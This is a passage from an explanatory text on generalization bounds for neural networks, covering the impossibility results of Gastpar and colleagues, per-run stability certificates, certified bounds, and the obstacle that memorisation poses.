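A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no rules, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs, and one of them is the true rule. The algorithm sees ten examples and returns a rule that fits them all. Each of the other 1,023 rules fits all ten with probability 1/1,024, so on average one wrong rule survives. If the algorithm has two rules to choose from, it picks the true one half the time. Its true error is then either 0 or about 0.5, while its training error is 0 in both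 cases. The sample is the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from it is off by about 0.25 or more in at least one of them. The algorithm is also unstable, because with one example fewer, two wrong rules survive on average, and it may switch to a rule that disagrees with its first choice on about half of all inputs.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that for algorithms of this kind, any estimate is off by nearly 0.25 or more at least 16% of the time. They prove a similar result for every rule class with a large enough VC dimension d, for sample sizes up to √d/10. With 50,000 examples, d must be at least 250 billion, about 150,000 times the number of weights in Inception. They list sample sizes between √d and d as an open question, so the second result doesn't settle the matter for networks of ordinary size.

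In the other direction, they prove that a tight bound exists if removing several training examples at once hardly changes the algorithm's loss. To see why, suppose we set aside 5,000 of 50,000 images and train on the other 45,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the new network's true error exceeds its error on the 5,000 images by more than about 0.017 with probability at most 5%. If the loss on new images is nearly the same with 45,000 training images as with 50,000, the 5,000 images also give a tight bound for the network trained on all 50,000. This argument doesn't use the training error, so a network can memorise many of its examples and still have a tight bound.

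Gastpar and colleagues also connect the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss, which measures how much the true error can still vary once we know the sample. In the example with two surviving rules, the true error is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its standard deviation given the sample is 0.25. They leave open whether any single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, review the evidence and conclude that it is still unclear whether explanations of this general kind, which show that a model does not overfit, apply to practical networks.

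### Certificates for a particular training run

Recent work tries to measure stability during training instead of deriving it from general properties of the loss. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, follows predictions through training and ignores the weights. As in Hardt's argument, two runs share their random choices and differ in one example. If Δ is the difference between their predictions, each step satisfies

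$$\Delta_{t+1} \le a_t\,\Delta_t + b_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the factor by which the step can stretch the existing difference and $b_t$ is the new difference it can add. Unrolling this over all the steps gives a limit on the final difference, which Katende calls a certificate. The result depends heavily on $a_t$. If $b_t$ is 0.001 throughout, then after 1,000 steps the limit is 0.1 for $a_t$ = 0.99, 1 for $a_t$ = 1 and about 2,100 for $a_t$ = 1.01.

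The results in this single-author preprint need some caution. Katende reports that the growth of the certificate predicted differences in generalisation between optimisers, step sizes and data sets. However, the experiments estimated $a_t$ and $b_t$ from quantities measured during training, so the numbers are not guarantees. Katende also claims that some accurate rules that fit their training data exactly have no small certificate, but only sketches a proof. The claim is still plausible, because the certificate covers the worst replacement and every input, and a rule that fits exactly must change its prediction at the replaced example to match the new label.

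Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute limits that hold with certainty for the training run at hand. Their software calculates, for each step, a range for every weight that is sure to contain the weight's value whichever single example someone replaces. From the final ranges they get a limit on the change in loss. It applies to the observed sample, but the expected gap is an average over all samples that the source could have produced. They therefore also compute limits for samples that differ from the observed one in k places, multiply each by a discount $e^{-bk}$, and take the largest result, B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

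$$\text{expected gap} \le B\,\exp\!\left(b\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tfrac{n b^2}{8}\right).$$

With b = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9 for any sample size.

With the discount, the random-label argument no longer applies. Giving random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images changes about 45,000 labels, and the discount for a sample that different is about $e^{-201}$. The network's behaviour on random labels therefore has practically no effect on the limit for the true labels.

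Memorisation is still an obstacle. The strictest version of the certificate uses the largest change in loss over all possible examples, which is close to 1 for any network that would fit a single wrongly labelled image. A milder version averages the change over new examples, but for a network that fits every training set exactly, this average equals the true error, as in the section on choosing one rule from a list. The Inception network has a true error of 0.14, so with the factor of 3.9, even a perfect calculation would give a limit of at least 0.55.

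Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report limits that are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other methods with a guarantee. Their tests range from toy problems to image classification and the classification heads of large language models. A classification head is the final layer, which turns a model's internal features into a label and contains a tiny share of the weights. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that this layer is much easier to certify than the rest. When they kept the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets, 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with about 18,100 when they retrained the whole network.
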